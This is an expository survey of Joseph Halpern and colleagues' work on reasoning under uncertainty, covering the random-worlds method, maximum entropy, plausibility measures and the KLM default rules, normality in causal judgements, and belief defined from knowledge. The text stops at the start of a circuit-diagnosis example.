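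Halpern worked out which axioms certainty obeys. If there are countably many worlds, an agent is certain of φ exactly when φ is true at every world to which she gives positive probability. These worlds have the same role for certainty as the worlds she considers possible have for knowledge. With one fixed assignment of probabilities, the axioms for certainty are exactly those of KD45, the standard system for belief. The consistency axiom holds because the probabilities sum to 1, so at least one world has positive probability. The knowledge axiom can fail, but only at worlds that together have probability 0. If every world has positive probability, false certainties are impossible and certainty obeys S5.

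So certainty in this sense is much more reliable than the KD45 axioms alone suggest. The axioms allow false beliefs and don't specify how common they are, but here the agent assigns probability 0 to having one, although its probabilities may be badly chosen.

An agent's probabilities may also vary from world to world. Halpern considered a condition called uniformity, which requires that if an agent at world s gives positive probability to world t, her probabilities at t are the same as at s. He proved that this is equivalent to a version of Miller's principle, which says that an agent's probability for φ, given that her probability for φ lies between a and b, lies between a and b. An agent who violated this principle might give rain a probability of 0.2 on the supposition that her probability for rain was at least 0.7. Certainty still obeys exactly the KD45 axioms when uniformity holds.

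Researchers are still extending this framework. Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, applies it to an attacker trying to find out a person's disease or income bracket. An attacker who gives three candidate values probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 has settled on the first, though it may be wrong. An attacker who gives them 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21 has not settled on any. Wang requires the threshold for settling on a value to be above 1/2, because otherwise two values could both reach it.

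### The random-worlds method

None of this determines which probabilities an agent should have. Halpern and Tuttle avoided inventing a probability where none was given, but a doctor choosing a treatment may need one. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996), Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Daphne Koller proposed a method for deriving one from whatever the doctor knows.

Suppose she knows that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that her patient Eric has jaundice. Bacchus and colleagues write this knowledge base as

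KB = (‖Hep(x) | Jaun(x)‖_x ≈ 0.8) ∧ Jaun(Eric).

The expression between the double bars is the proportion of people with jaundice who have hepatitis. It is a fact about a world, so the statistical statement is either true or false in each world. A degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis instead depends on the whole set of worlds and their probabilities.

For a population of N people, a world specifies who has each property and whom each name refers to. With the two properties and the name "Eric", there are 4^N × N worlds. The method treats them all as equally likely, on the principle of indifference: the knowledge base contains everything the doctor knows, so she has no reason to favour any world in advance. Her degree of belief in φ is the fraction of the worlds fitting KB in which φ is true:

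Pr_N^τ(φ | KB) = (number of worlds where φ and KB are true) / (number of worlds where KB is true).

Here τ is the tolerance, which says how close to 0.8 counts as "about 80%". Since the doctor knows only that the population is large and the tolerance small, the final degree of belief is a limit:

Pr_∞(φ | KB) = lim_(τ→0) lim_(N→∞) Pr_N^τ(φ | KB).

The population must grow before the tolerance shrinks. If the tolerance shrank first, the proportion would have to be exactly 80%, which is possible only if the number of people with jaundice is a multiple of five. The formal definition also covers cases where the fraction keeps oscillating as N grows. If the fraction does not settle on a single value even as τ shrinks, there is no degree of belief.

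We can work out the answer for Eric by grouping the worlds that agree on who has jaundice and who has hepatitis. Within a group, the worlds differ only in whom "Eric" refers to. If a group has ten people with jaundice and eight of them have hepatitis, "Eric" can refer to any of the ten, and he has hepatitis in eight of the ten worlds. In every group that fits the statistic, the fraction of worlds where Eric has hepatitis is within τ of 0.8, so the fraction over all groups is too. As τ shrinks to 0, the degree of belief becomes exactly 0.8.

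### Specific and irrelevant information

Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that we should judge an individual by the narrowest class he belongs to for which we have suitable statistics. Bacchus and colleagues proved that the random-worlds method gives the same answer in many simple cases without assuming this rule. If the doctor also learns that at most 5% of people have hepatitis, her degree of belief about Eric does not change, because the argument above applies to any extra information that does not mention him.

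She may also learn more about Eric himself. The table shows her degree of belief that he has hepatitis, depending on whether she has a separate statistic for jaundiced patients with fever.

| What she knows about Eric | No separate statistic for fever | Almost all jaundiced patients with fever have hepatitis |
|---|---|---|
| He has jaundice | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| He has jaundice and is tall | 0.8 | 0.8 |
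| He has jaundice and a fever and is tall | 0.8 | 1 |

The patient's height makes no difference because nothing in the knowledge base connects it with hepatitis. Counting every world equally is then like tossing a separate fair coin to decide whether each person is tall, so height gives no information about health. Fever is irrelevant for the same reason until the doctor has a statistic that links it to hepatitis.

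The same method handles defaults, statements such as "birds typically fly", if we read them as "almost all birds fly". If penguins are birds that typically do not fly, and Tweety is a yellow penguin, the method gives probability 0 to his flying. If birds are also typically warm-blooded, it gives probability 1 to his being warm-blooded, even though he is unusual in not flying. Several earlier default-reasoning systems could not draw this second conclusion.

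Reichenbach's rule also has trouble with artificial classes. One such class consists of Eric and everyone who has jaundice but not hepatitis. Eric belongs to it, it is narrower than the class of people with jaundice, and almost nobody in it has hepatitis. A doctor following the rule would therefore conclude that Eric almost certainly doesn't have hepatitis. Random worlds avoids this mistake. The statistic for the artificial class is true in almost every world that fits her original knowledge, so adding it excludes almost none of them.

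Often no single class is the narrowest. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose a proportion α of Quakers and a proportion β of Republicans are pacifists, and that very few people are both Quakers and Republicans. The degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist is then

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

If 80% of Quakers and 80% of Republicans are pacifists, the probability that someone who is both is a pacifist comes out at about 0.94, because two separate pieces of evidence point the same way. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, the limit does not exist. Its value would depend on which tolerance shrinks faster, meaning which default is stronger, and the knowledge base does not include that information. Bacchus and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage, because it shows what information is missing.

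The formula can mislead when the proportions are low. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease affects 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers. If very few people are in both groups, the formula gives Fred a risk of only 1.7%, because it treats 1/2 as neutral and so counts both figures as evidence against heart disease. A doctor would compare them with the rate in the whole population, but the method can use that rate only if the knowledge base includes it.

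### Maximum entropy

When the knowledge base mentions only properties of individuals, and no relations between them, one can often find the answer without counting worlds. With k properties, there are 2^k possible combinations, and each world has some proportion p_j of its population in each combination j. The entropy of these proportions is

H(p) = −Σ p_j ln p_j,

which is largest when the population is spread evenly over the combinations. The number of worlds with proportions p grows roughly like e^(N·H(p)). In a large population, almost all the worlds that fit the knowledge base therefore have proportions close to those with the highest entropy that it allows.

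For example, take 100 animals and one property, being black. There are about 3,400 times as many worlds with 50 black animals as with 30, and the ratio grows exponentially with the number of animals. Now suppose that 10% of the animals are birds and 20% of the birds are black. Nothing is known about the colour of the other animals, so in almost all worlds about half of them are black. The degree of belief that an arbitrary animal, Clyde, is black is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47.

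Grove, Halpern and Koller give the full proofs in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*. Researchers had already used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among probability distributions, usually on the grounds that the distribution with the highest entropy adds the least information. The random-worlds method supports the same choice by counting worlds, and people can use existing maximum-entropy algorithms to calculate its degrees of belief. This shortcut is generally unavailable if the knowledge base includes relations such as "Eric infected Tom". Calculating degrees of belief is then, in general, even harder than deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, which no algorithm can always do.

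### Dependence on language

Treating all worlds as equally likely gives different results depending on how we describe them. If "white" is the only property in the language, the degree of belief that a particular object is white is 1/2. If we divide non-white objects into red and blue, that degree of belief falls to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object.

Bacchus and colleagues discuss three replies. One could look for a method that does not depend on the language, but Halpern and Koller proved that essentially no interesting method that goes beyond deduction can be independent of representation in their sense. Using intervals instead of single numbers does not avoid this result. One could also accept the dependence on language, on the grounds that choosing a vocabulary already expresses a view about which distinctions matter. Bacchus and colleagues admit that a designer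 would then need guidance on choosing the vocabulary, and that this is a hard problem.

The most useful reply seems to be to check which conclusions stay the same when the language changes. Suppose half of all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Opus may or may not be one. With the properties "bird" and "flies", the degree of belief that Opus is a bird is 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird", there are three kinds of individual (flying birds, other birds and everything else), and the degree of belief becomes 2/3. But the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 1/2 in both languages, because it comes from a statistic. The doctor's 0.8 for Eric also comes from a statistic. The numbers for Opus and the white object come from the vocabulary alone, so it would be unwise to base a decision on them.

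The most straightforward ways of representing causes and effects lead to odd conclusions about what will happen after an action. Bacchus and colleagues report that a different representation gives sensible conclusions.

### Learning from samples

The method also does not support the obvious inference from a sample. If 90% of the birds in a large sample fly, random worlds still gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that a bird outside the sample flies, although we would expect about 90% of other birds to fly as well. The method treats the birds inside and outside the sample as unrelated populations, as if a separate coin toss decided whether each bird could fly. Rudolf Carnap, who had studied a similar method, apparently lost his enthusiasm for it for this reason.

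This is a more serious problem than dependence on language, because real statistics usually come from samples. Nobody has examined every patient with jaundice, so the figure of 80% must be a generalisation, and the method cannot justify it. Bacchus and colleagues suggest finding a representation in which individuals do not acquire their properties independently. Alternatively, the knowledge base could include the statement that the sample is probably representative, though someone would still have to make that judgement.

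They also describe a variant, random propensities, which assumes that birds have some unknown tendency to fly and that all strengths of this tendency are equally likely at first, so each bird that flies is evidence that others do too. This variant does learn from samples, but also from unrepresentative groups. Given that all giraffes are tall, it infers that almost everything is tall.

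## 1995 to 2001: plausibility measures and default reasoning

The random-worlds method treats "birds typically fly" as a statement about proportions, "almost all birds fly". But many people who accept the default have no proportion in mind, and may mean only that a flying bird is more normal than a flightless one. In 1995 Halpern and Nir Friedman, then at Stanford, introduced plausibility measures, a way of representing uncertainty that covers both readings. Plausibility measures do not require numbers, and they allow some pairs of events to be incomparable.

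### Plausibility measures

In a probability space, a function Pr assigns numbers to subsets of a set W of worlds. Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, replace Pr with a function Pl, whose values come from a partially ordered set D. In a partial order, every value is at least as high as itself, the relation "at least as high as" is transitive, and two different values are never each at least as high as the other. Two values may also be incomparable. D must contain a lowest value ⊥ and a highest value ⊤, with Pl(∅) = ⊥ and Pl(W) = ⊤. The only other condition is:

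**A1.** If A ⊆ B, then Pl(A) ≤ Pl(B).

For example, rain tomorrow must be at least as plausible as rain tomorrow afternoon. Friedman and Halpern knew of no systematic approach to uncertainty that violates A1, but A1 can fail when Pl measures something else. In their 1995 paper, *Plausibility Measures*, they consider letting Pl(A) measure how happy someone would be to know only that the actual world is in A. She might be happier knowing that it is w than knowing only that it is w or w′.

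Suppose a lamp does not light, and exactly one of three parts is faulty: the bulb, the fuse or the wiring. There are several ways to measure how plausible each fault is.

- **Probability.** The value of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its worlds.
- **Belief functions** (Glenn Shafer, 1976). One distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of worlds, and the belief in a set is the mass on all the sets inside it. In the table below, there is a mass of 0.5 on the bulb, 0.2 on "fuse or wiring" with nothing to favour either, and 0.3 on all three faults together.
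- **Possibility measures.** Each world gets a number between 0 and 1, and a set gets the value of its most possible world.
- **Ranking functions** (Wolfgang Spohn, 1988). Each world gets a degree of surprise, with 0 for "not surprising", and a set is as surprising as its least surprising world. Lower numbers therefore mean higher plausibility. One can think of rank n as a probability of roughly εⁿ, where ε is tiny.
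- **Preference orders.** There are no numbers, only a record of which worlds are more normal than which. Here the bulb is a more normal fault than either of the others, which are incomparable.

| Measure | Bulb | Fuse | Wiring | Fuse or wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Belief function | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Possibility measure | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ranking function | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
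| Preference order | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | A new value above d₂ and d₃ but below d₁ |

All five satisfy A1. For the preference order, Friedman and Halpern give each world its own value and add values for sets as needed.

### Six rules for defaults

A default φ → ψ reads "if φ, then typically ψ". Dubois and Prade (1994) explain in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* why ordinary logic handles defaults badly. "All birds fly" leads to a contradiction as soon as we meet a penguin. "All birds except penguins fly" avoids this, but its list of exceptions is never complete, and it does not apply to Tweety if all we know is that he is a bird.

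By the early 1990s researchers had several ways of making "birds typically fly" precise:

- With a preference order, Tweety flies in the most normal worlds where he is a bird.
- In ε-semantics, which Ernest Adams and Judea Pearl developed, there is an infinite sequence of probability measures. The probability that Tweety flies, given that he is a bird, approaches 1 along the sequence.
- With a possibility measure, it is more possible that Tweety is a flying bird than that he is a flightless one.
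- With a ranking function, it is less surprising that he is a flying bird than that he is a flightless one.

On each approach, a default follows from a set of defaults if it is true in every structure of the relevant kind where the whole set is true. The approaches express quite different ideas, but exactly the same defaults follow on all of them, namely those derivable from six rules that Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor (KLM) discussed in 1990.

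| Rule | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left logical equivalence | From φ → ψ, infer φ′ → ψ if φ and φ′ are logically equivalent | If small brown birds typically fly, then brown small birds typically fly |
| Right weakening | From φ → ψ, infer φ → ψ′ if ψ logically implies ψ′ | If birds typically fly, then birds typically fly or swim |
| Reflexivity | φ → φ | Birds are typically birds |
| AND | From φ → ψ₁ and φ → ψ₂, infer φ → ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | If birds typically fly and typically build nests, then birds typically do both |
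| OR | From φ₁ → ψ and φ₂ → ψ, infer φ₁ ∨ φ₂ → ψ | If swallows typically fly and gulls typically fly, then animals that are swallows or gulls typically fly |
| Cautious monotonicity | From φ → ψ₁ and φ → ψ₂, infer φ ∧ ψ₂ → ψ₁ | If birds typically fly and typically build nests, then birds that build nests typically fly |

These rules allow exceptions. Suppose that penguins are typically birds, birds typically fly, and penguins typically do not fly. Cautious monotonicity then implies that penguins that are birds typically do not fly. To infer the opposite from "birds typically fly", we would also need to assume that birds are typically penguins.

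We can also derive that birds are typically not penguins. Let χ be the statement "if Tweety is a penguin, he does not fly". If Tweety is a bird and a penguin, χ is typically true, and if he is a bird but not a penguin, χ is trivially true. By OR, χ is typically true if he is a bird. Since birds also typically fly, it follows by AND that a bird typically both flies and satisfies χ, which is impossible for a penguin.

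Pearl called it remarkable that such different interpretations should give identical conclusions. To find out why, Friedman and Halpern defined the truth of a default for any plausibility measure. Writing Pl(φ) for the plausibility of the set of worlds where φ is true, they say that

φ → ψ is true if and only if Pl(φ) = ⊥ or Pl(φ ∧ ψ) > Pl(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

Possibility measures and ranking functions already use this definition. Friedman and Halpern also showed how to turn any preference order, or any sequence of probability measures, into a plausibility measure that makes the same defaults true.

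### Why "more likely than not" breaks the rules

Left logical equivalence, right weakening and reflexivity hold for every plausibility measure. Right weakening, for example, follows from A1 because replacing "flies" with "flies or swims" can only enlarge the set of worlds that favour the default and shrink the set that counts against it.

The other three rules can fail. If Pl is an ordinary probability measure and φ has positive probability, the definition makes φ → ψ true exactly when the probability of ψ given φ is above 1/2. Let q be "this bird sings" and r "this bird migrates", with

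Pr(q ∧ r) = 0.2, Pr(q ∧ ¬r) = 0.4 and Pr(¬q ∧ r) = 0.4.

The probabilities of q and r are both 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the bird typically sings and typically migrates. But the probability that it does both is only 0.2, so AND fails. Cautious monotonicity fails too, because the probability that the bird sings, given that it migrates, is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

OR can fail when two groups overlap. Suppose a club has 100 members. The 40 who play both chess and bridge are left-handed, while the 30 who play only chess and the 30 who play only bridge are right-handed. Then most of the chess players (40 of 70) and most of the bridge players (40 of 70) are left-handed, but only 40 of the 100 members are.

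A higher threshold does not help. Suppose we accept whatever has a probability above 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so we accept that it will lose. Applying AND repeatedly, we conclude that every ticket will lose, even though one must win. ε-semantics keeps AND by requiring the probability to approach 1, which a fixed 0.999 does not. Someone who accepts the KLM rules therefore cannot consistently hold both that each of the 1,000 tickets typically loses and that one of them typically wins, though both seem reasonable.

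### When the rules are sound

Friedman and Halpern found that two further conditions are exactly what the KLM rules need:

**A2.** If A, B and C are pairwise disjoint, Pl(A ∪ B) > Pl(C) and Pl(A ∪ C) > Pl(B), then Pl(A) > Pl(B ∪ C).

**A3.** If Pl(A) = Pl(B) = ⊥, then Pl(A ∪ B) = ⊥.

A2 implies that if A is more plausible than B and more plausible than C, it is also more plausible than B ∪ C. Probability doesn't guarantee this, because two less probable alternatives can together be more probable than A. In the bird example, A is the set of worlds where the bird sings and migrates, B the set where it only sings, and C the set where it only migrates. A ∪ B is more probable than C (0.6 to 0.4), and A ∪ C is more probable than B (0.6 to 0.4). But A is less probable than B ∪ C (0.2 to 0.8), so these probabilities violate A2.

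Possibility measures satisfy A2 because the value of a union is the maximum of its parts' values. If the larger of A's and B's values exceeds C's, and the larger of A's and C's exceeds B's, then A's value must be the highest of the three. In ε-semantics, if the probabilities of A ∪ B and A ∪ C, given A ∪ B ∪ C, both approach 1, then those of C and B approach 0, so A's approaches 1. Preference orders and ranking functions also satisfy both conditions.

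Belief functions do not always satisfy A3. The one in the table violates it, since "fuse" and "wiring" each have the lowest value, 0, but "fuse or wiring" has 0.2. Dubois and Prade made a similar distinction in *Numerical representations of acceptance*, also from 1995. They define accepting a proposition as having more confidence in it than in its negation. Possibility measures guarantee that someone who accepts two propositions also accepts their conjunction, but probability and belief functions generally do not.

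A plausibility structure consists of a set of worlds, a plausibility measure and an interpretation. The soundness theorem is that the KLM rules are sound for a class of these structures if and only if every structure in the class satisfies A2 and A3.

Friedman and Halpern prove that the two conditions are enough by showing that A2, given A1, is equivalent to AND restated in terms of sets. Cautious monotonicity follows easily. Suppose birds typically fly and typically build nests. By AND, birds that do both are more plausible than all other birds together. By A1, they are also more plausible than birds that build nests but do not fly, since these are only some of the other birds. So birds that build nests typically fly.

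For OR, suppose swallows and gulls each typically fly. Flying swallows and gulls together are more plausible than flightless swallows and more plausible than flightless gulls. By A2, they are also more plausible than the two flightless groups combined, which is the conclusion of OR. A3 is needed when swallows and gulls both have plausibility ⊥. Any default about either is then trivially true because its condition is impossible, and A3 ensures that "swallow or gull" is impossible too.

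Conversely, suppose a structure violates A2 for some sets A, B and C. Then "if A, B or C, then typically not B" and "if A, B or C, then typically not C" are both true, but "if A, B or C, then typically neither B nor C" is false, so AND fails. Similarly, if a structure violates A3, OR fails.

### When the rules are complete

Soundness explains why the different approaches all obey the KLM rules, but not why none of them obeys any others. For that, Friedman and Halpern call a class of structures rich if, for any list of two or more mutually exclusive formulas φ₁, …, φₙ, it contains a structure where

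Pl(φ₁) > Pl(φ₂) > … > Pl(φₙ) = ⊥.

A rich class of structures allows any ranking of mutually exclusive alternatives. The completeness theorem applies to classes whose structures all satisfy A2 and A3. Such a class is rich if and only if the KLM rules can derive every default that follows in it from a finite set of defaults.

Suppose the class is rich and the rules do not yield a certain default from a finite set Δ. By an earlier theorem of Lehmann and Magidor, some preference order then makes Δ true and the default false. Friedman and Halpern had shown that such an order always exists with finitely many worlds in a single line, from most to least normal. One can describe each world with a formula that lists which of the relevant basic statements are true there, and add a last formula for "none of these". Because the class is rich, it contains a structure that ranks these formulas in the same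 order. By A2, each formula is more plausible than all the later ones together, so the structure makes the same defaults true as the preference order does. The structure therefore makes Δ true and the default false, so the default does not follow from Δ in the class.

If the class is not rich, it lacks some ranking φ₁ > φ₂ > … > φₙ = ⊥. Let Δ consist of defaults that force this order, such as "if φ₁ or φ₂, then typically φ₁". In this class, these defaults can all be true only if φₙ₋₁ also has plausibility ⊥. So within the class, Δ entails that φₙ₋₁ is impossible, but the rules cannot derive this.

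All the approaches to "birds typically fly" listed above give rich classes that satisfy A2 and A3. Friedman and Halpern conclude that the agreement among these approaches, which had seemed surprising, was "almost inevitable". The theorem also shows that a semantics proposed by Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson is an exception. It ranks formulas by how strongly an agent expects them, and it treats only logical contradictions as completely implausible, so one cannot use a default to state that nothing is both white and black all over. Its class is therefore not rich, and extra defaults follow.

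### Going beyond the rules

The KLM rules are very weak. They do not let us infer "red birds typically fly" from "birds typically fly", because they don't rule out that red birds are exceptions, like penguins. Cautious monotonicity would allow the inference only if birds were typically red.

Lehmann and Magidor tried to get more conclusions by considering only preference orders that sort worlds into levels of normality. In such an order, if birds typically fly, then either red birds typically fly or birds are typically not red. But in some of these orders, birds are typically not red and red birds typically do not fly. A conclusion has to be true in all of them, so the same defaults follow as before. Friedman and Halpern's theorem explains this, because the restricted class is still rich.

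It also shows two ways to reach stronger conclusions. One is to use a class of structures that is not rich, for example by requiring that colour and flight be independent. Friedman and Halpern knew of nobody who had tried this. The other is to select one or a few preferred structures for each set of defaults and accept whatever is true in them. Most researchers who wanted stronger conclusions did this.

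Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure, for example, selects the ranking in which every world is as normal as the defaults allow. For the three defaults about birds and penguins, a world gets rank 0 if it violates none of them, rank 1 if it violates only "birds typically fly", and rank 2 if it violates either default about penguins. If Tweety is a red bird, the lowest (most normal) rank is 0 for worlds where he flies and 1 for worlds where he does not, so red birds typically fly. If he is a penguin, the lowest rank is 2 for worlds where he flies and 1 for worlds where he does not, so penguins typically do not fly.

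The choice of structure matters, as Dubois and Prade show by adding "birds typically have legs". A legless penguin that does not fly violates two defaults about birds, but it still gets rank 1, the same as a flightless penguin with legs, so rational closure does not support the conclusion that penguins typically have legs. The random-worlds method, which also uses a single privileged measure, does support conclusions of this kind, such as that a penguin is warm-blooded. Some methods that rank worlds by how many defaults they violate can do so too. According to Dubois and Prade, these methods give odd results in other cases and depend on how one writes the defaults. Friedman and Halpern's theorem shows that some such choice is necessary, but not which one to make.

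### Is the notion too general?

On its own, A1 supports only three of the six KLM rules, and nobody can calculate much with values that may not be comparable, so one may doubt whether plausibility measures are useful. In *Plausibility Measures*, Friedman and Halpern argue that the lack of structure is an advantage, because one can add structure "as needed" and see exactly which assumption each result depends on. Their theorems about defaults support this. More structured frameworks by Adnan Darwiche and Emil Weydert started with operations that resemble addition and multiplication, and could not fully represent preference orders. One can add such operations later when they are useful, as Halpern did in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2001).

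Friedman and Halpern also asked whether plausibility measures are needed. Simple defaults do not require them, because the older approaches support the same conclusions. The answer changes when defaults contain "all" and "some". In *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited*, Friedman, Halpern and Koller consider a lottery in which each individual typically does not win, but typically someone does. With the most straightforward use of preference orders, each individual loses in all the most normal worlds, so nobody wins in any of them. But someone must also win in each of them, so there can be no most normal worlds, and every default becomes trivially true.

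Plausibility measures avoid this. Suppose there are infinitely many tickets, exactly one of which wins, and one world for each possible winner. Give the empty set the value 0, every other finite set 1/2 and every infinite set 1. This measure satisfies A1, A2 and A3. Ticket 7 typically loses, because it wins in one world and loses in infinitely many. The same is true of every other ticket, though some ticket wins in every world. Of the approaches that Friedman and colleagues compared, only ε-semantics and plausibility measures handled such cases properly. (With finitely many tickets, AND still leads to a contradiction.)

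Dubois and Prade preferred a more specific notion, possibility. In their 1994 survey, they require a theory of plausible reasoning to distinguish general knowledge from facts about the case at hand, to represent ignorance without bias, and to allow new information to overturn conclusions. They argue that a single probability measure cannot represent ignorance. If all we know is that one of three worlds is actual, and each gets a positive probability, then "it is world 1" is less probable than "it is world 1 or 2", even though we don't know whether either statement is true. A possibility measure can give all three worlds the value 1, which makes both statements and their negations fully possible.

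Dubois and Prade measure certainty by necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the negation. In this example both statements have necessity 0. For the lamp, the necessity that the bulb is at fault is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The necessity of a conjunction is the lower of the two necessities, so necessity satisfies the AND rule. A Bayesian could object that "world 1 or 2" is clearly the safer bet. Dubois and Prade answer that plausible reasoning concerns what to believe, and that degrees of belief need not be betting rates.

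Possibility theory also has practical advantages. An expert only has to rank the worlds, because any ordering of events with the right properties corresponds to a possibility measure, a theorem cited in *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013). Dubois and Prade add that one can compute rational closure from such a ranking, and that this is roughly as hard as reasoning in propositional logic. So the case for possibility theory is stronger when building a system that draws conclusions. Its main drawback is that every two worlds must be comparable. Someone who has no view on whether a blown fuse is more normal than faulty wiring still has to rank one above the other or declare them equal.

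### Normality and causation

Halpern later used orderings of this kind to explain judgements about causes. The definition he developed with Judea Pearl starts with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, an event counts as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, possibly with some other variables fixed at suitable values. Suppose lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match there, and either is enough to start a fire. Without the lightning, the match would still have started the fire. But if there had been no match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. The match counts as a cause for the same reason.

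In another example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who does not know this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the presence of the antidote is enough for survival, so the equations have the same form as for the fire. Under the definition, the antidote is therefore a cause of survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison, but most people disagree that it is a cause.

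A definition that uses only the equations must treat the two cases alike, so Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a ranking of worlds by normality. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, developed this into a fuller account, using a partial ordering that allows ties. To show that an event is a cause, one must describe a world, called a witness, where neither the event nor the outcome occurs. They require the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world.

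For the antidote, the witness is a world with poison and no antidote. Normally, coffee contains neither. The actual world is abnormal because of the antidote, and the witness is abnormal because of the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore treat the two worlds as incomparable, so the antidote is not a cause. Halpern's earlier version had to rank one above the other, which seemed less natural. Under the new account, the assassin's restraint is also not a cause of the victim's survival, since it has the same witness. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive, though some readers may.

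The ordering can also be used to grade causes by how normal their best witnesses are. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Department policy lets assistants take pens, but not professors. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. The two actions play the same role in the equations, since there would have been no problem if either person had left the pens alone. But the witness for the professor's action is a world where only the assistant takes a pen, which is more normal than one where only the professor does, so the professor's action is the better cause.

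Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant had done nothing different, which suggests that people judge a cause partly by comparing it with the other causes.

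In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, causation depends partly on what people consider normal. They argue that the equations describe the objective part, while picking out "the" cause assigns responsibility, where norms are relevant. They also show that their account can fit very different opinions, each with a different ordering of what is normal. If a neighbour does not water someone's flowers in hot weather and the flowers die, some philosophers count the omission as a cause, others never do, and others do so only if the neighbour was supposed to water them.

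Because of this flexibility, the account predicts nothing until someone fixes the ordering, and basing the ordering on the causal judgements the account is meant to explain would be circular. The pen experiment avoids this circularity because the department's policy is known in advance. A norm such as "don't cause problems" would not work, since we would have to know who caused the problem before we could tell who had violated the norm.

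## 1997 to 1999: belief defined from knowledge and plausibility

An ordering of worlds by normality can also determine what an agent believes. Someone who parked her car this morning believes it is still there because theft is much less plausible, but she does not know it, since a thief may have taken it. A KD45 model of belief specifies only which worlds fit her beliefs, not why she has them or what she will believe if she finds the space empty. To account for both, Friedman and Halpern defined belief in terms of knowledge and plausibility, and then added time.

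### Knowing what is plausible

On their definition, an agent believes φ if she knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ. In symbols,

B_i φ ⇔ K_i(true → φ),

where "true → φ" is the default "typically φ", evaluated with agent i's own plausibility measure.

The definition includes knowledge because an agent may be unsure what is plausible. Suppose Alice does not know whether it typically rains in San Francisco in summer. In some of the worlds she considers possible, her measure makes rain more plausible than no rain, and in others less plausible. She therefore believes neither that it will rain nor that it will not. If she had the same measure in all these worlds, she would know whether rain was typical.

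Allowing several measures also weakens the main objection to ranking all worlds in a single order. Someone with no view on whether a blown fuse is more normal than faulty wiring no longer has to choose. She can consider two rankings possible, one in each order, and then she does not believe that either fault is more plausible.

Three conditions make belief obey the KD45 axioms.

| Condition | What it requires | What it adds to belief |
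|---|---|---|
| Qualitative plausibility | Every measure satisfies A2 and A3 | The distribution axiom |
| Consistency | An agent gives plausibility only to worlds she considers possible | Both introspection axioms |
| Normality | No agent finds everything completely implausible | The axiom that she does not believe a contradiction |

If an agent believes φ, she knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ. Since knowledge obeys S5, she knows that she knows this, so she knows that she believes φ. By the consistency condition she believes whatever she knows, so she also believes that she believes φ. This is positive introspection, and negative introspection follows in the same way. The knowledge axiom T can fail for belief, because the actual world may be one of the less plausible ones. Friedman and Halpern proved that with all three conditions the KD45 axioms are sound and complete for belief.

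Two principles then connect the operators: B_i φ ⇒ K_i B_i φ (agents know what they believe) and K_i φ ⇒ B_i φ (they believe what they know). Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann had already argued for both in 1988. Another logician, Voorbraak, rejected the second and proposed B_i φ ⇒ B_i K_i φ, on the grounds that people cannot tell their beliefs from their knowledge. If his principle were added to the others, an agent could believe only what she knew. If she believed φ without knowing it, she would believe that she knew it. By negative introspection she would also know, and therefore believe, that she did not know it, so her beliefs would be contradictory. Friedman and Halpern's agents can recognise that their beliefs might be wrong, which seems right for the woman with the parked car.

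With finitely many worlds and a single measure, an agent believes exactly what is true in all the most plausible worlds. With infinitely many worlds, this can fail. In the infinite lottery, she can believe of each ticket that it will lose, although in every world one ticket wins. No possibility relation can represent those beliefs without making her believe a contradiction.

### A prior over runs

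To describe how beliefs change, Friedman and Halpern return to systems of runs, where each run is one complete history. An agent starts with a prior plausibility measure on the runs. As she learns things, she discards the runs that her information rules out and keeps the relative plausibility of the rest. That is, for any sets of runs A, B and C,

Pl(A | C) ≤ Pl(B | C) if and only if Pl(A ∩ C) ≤ Pl(B ∩ C).

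Her plausibility measure at a given time comes from the runs that remain. This assumes that she always knows the time and never forgets anything.

The prior has to be on runs because an agent's local state changes whenever she learns something. The points she considers possible afterwards are all different from those she considered possible before, so she cannot get from one set to the other by discarding points. But the same run can pass through both sets.

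Plausibility also avoids a familiar problem with probability. An agent who gave an event probability 0 cannot condition on it if it happens. If belief means probability 1, she has this problem whenever one of her beliefs turns out to be false. With plausibility, she can condition on any event that she did not consider completely implausible. Someone still has to supply the prior, as in Bayesian statistics.

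### Diagnosing a circuit

A full adder is a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has five components:

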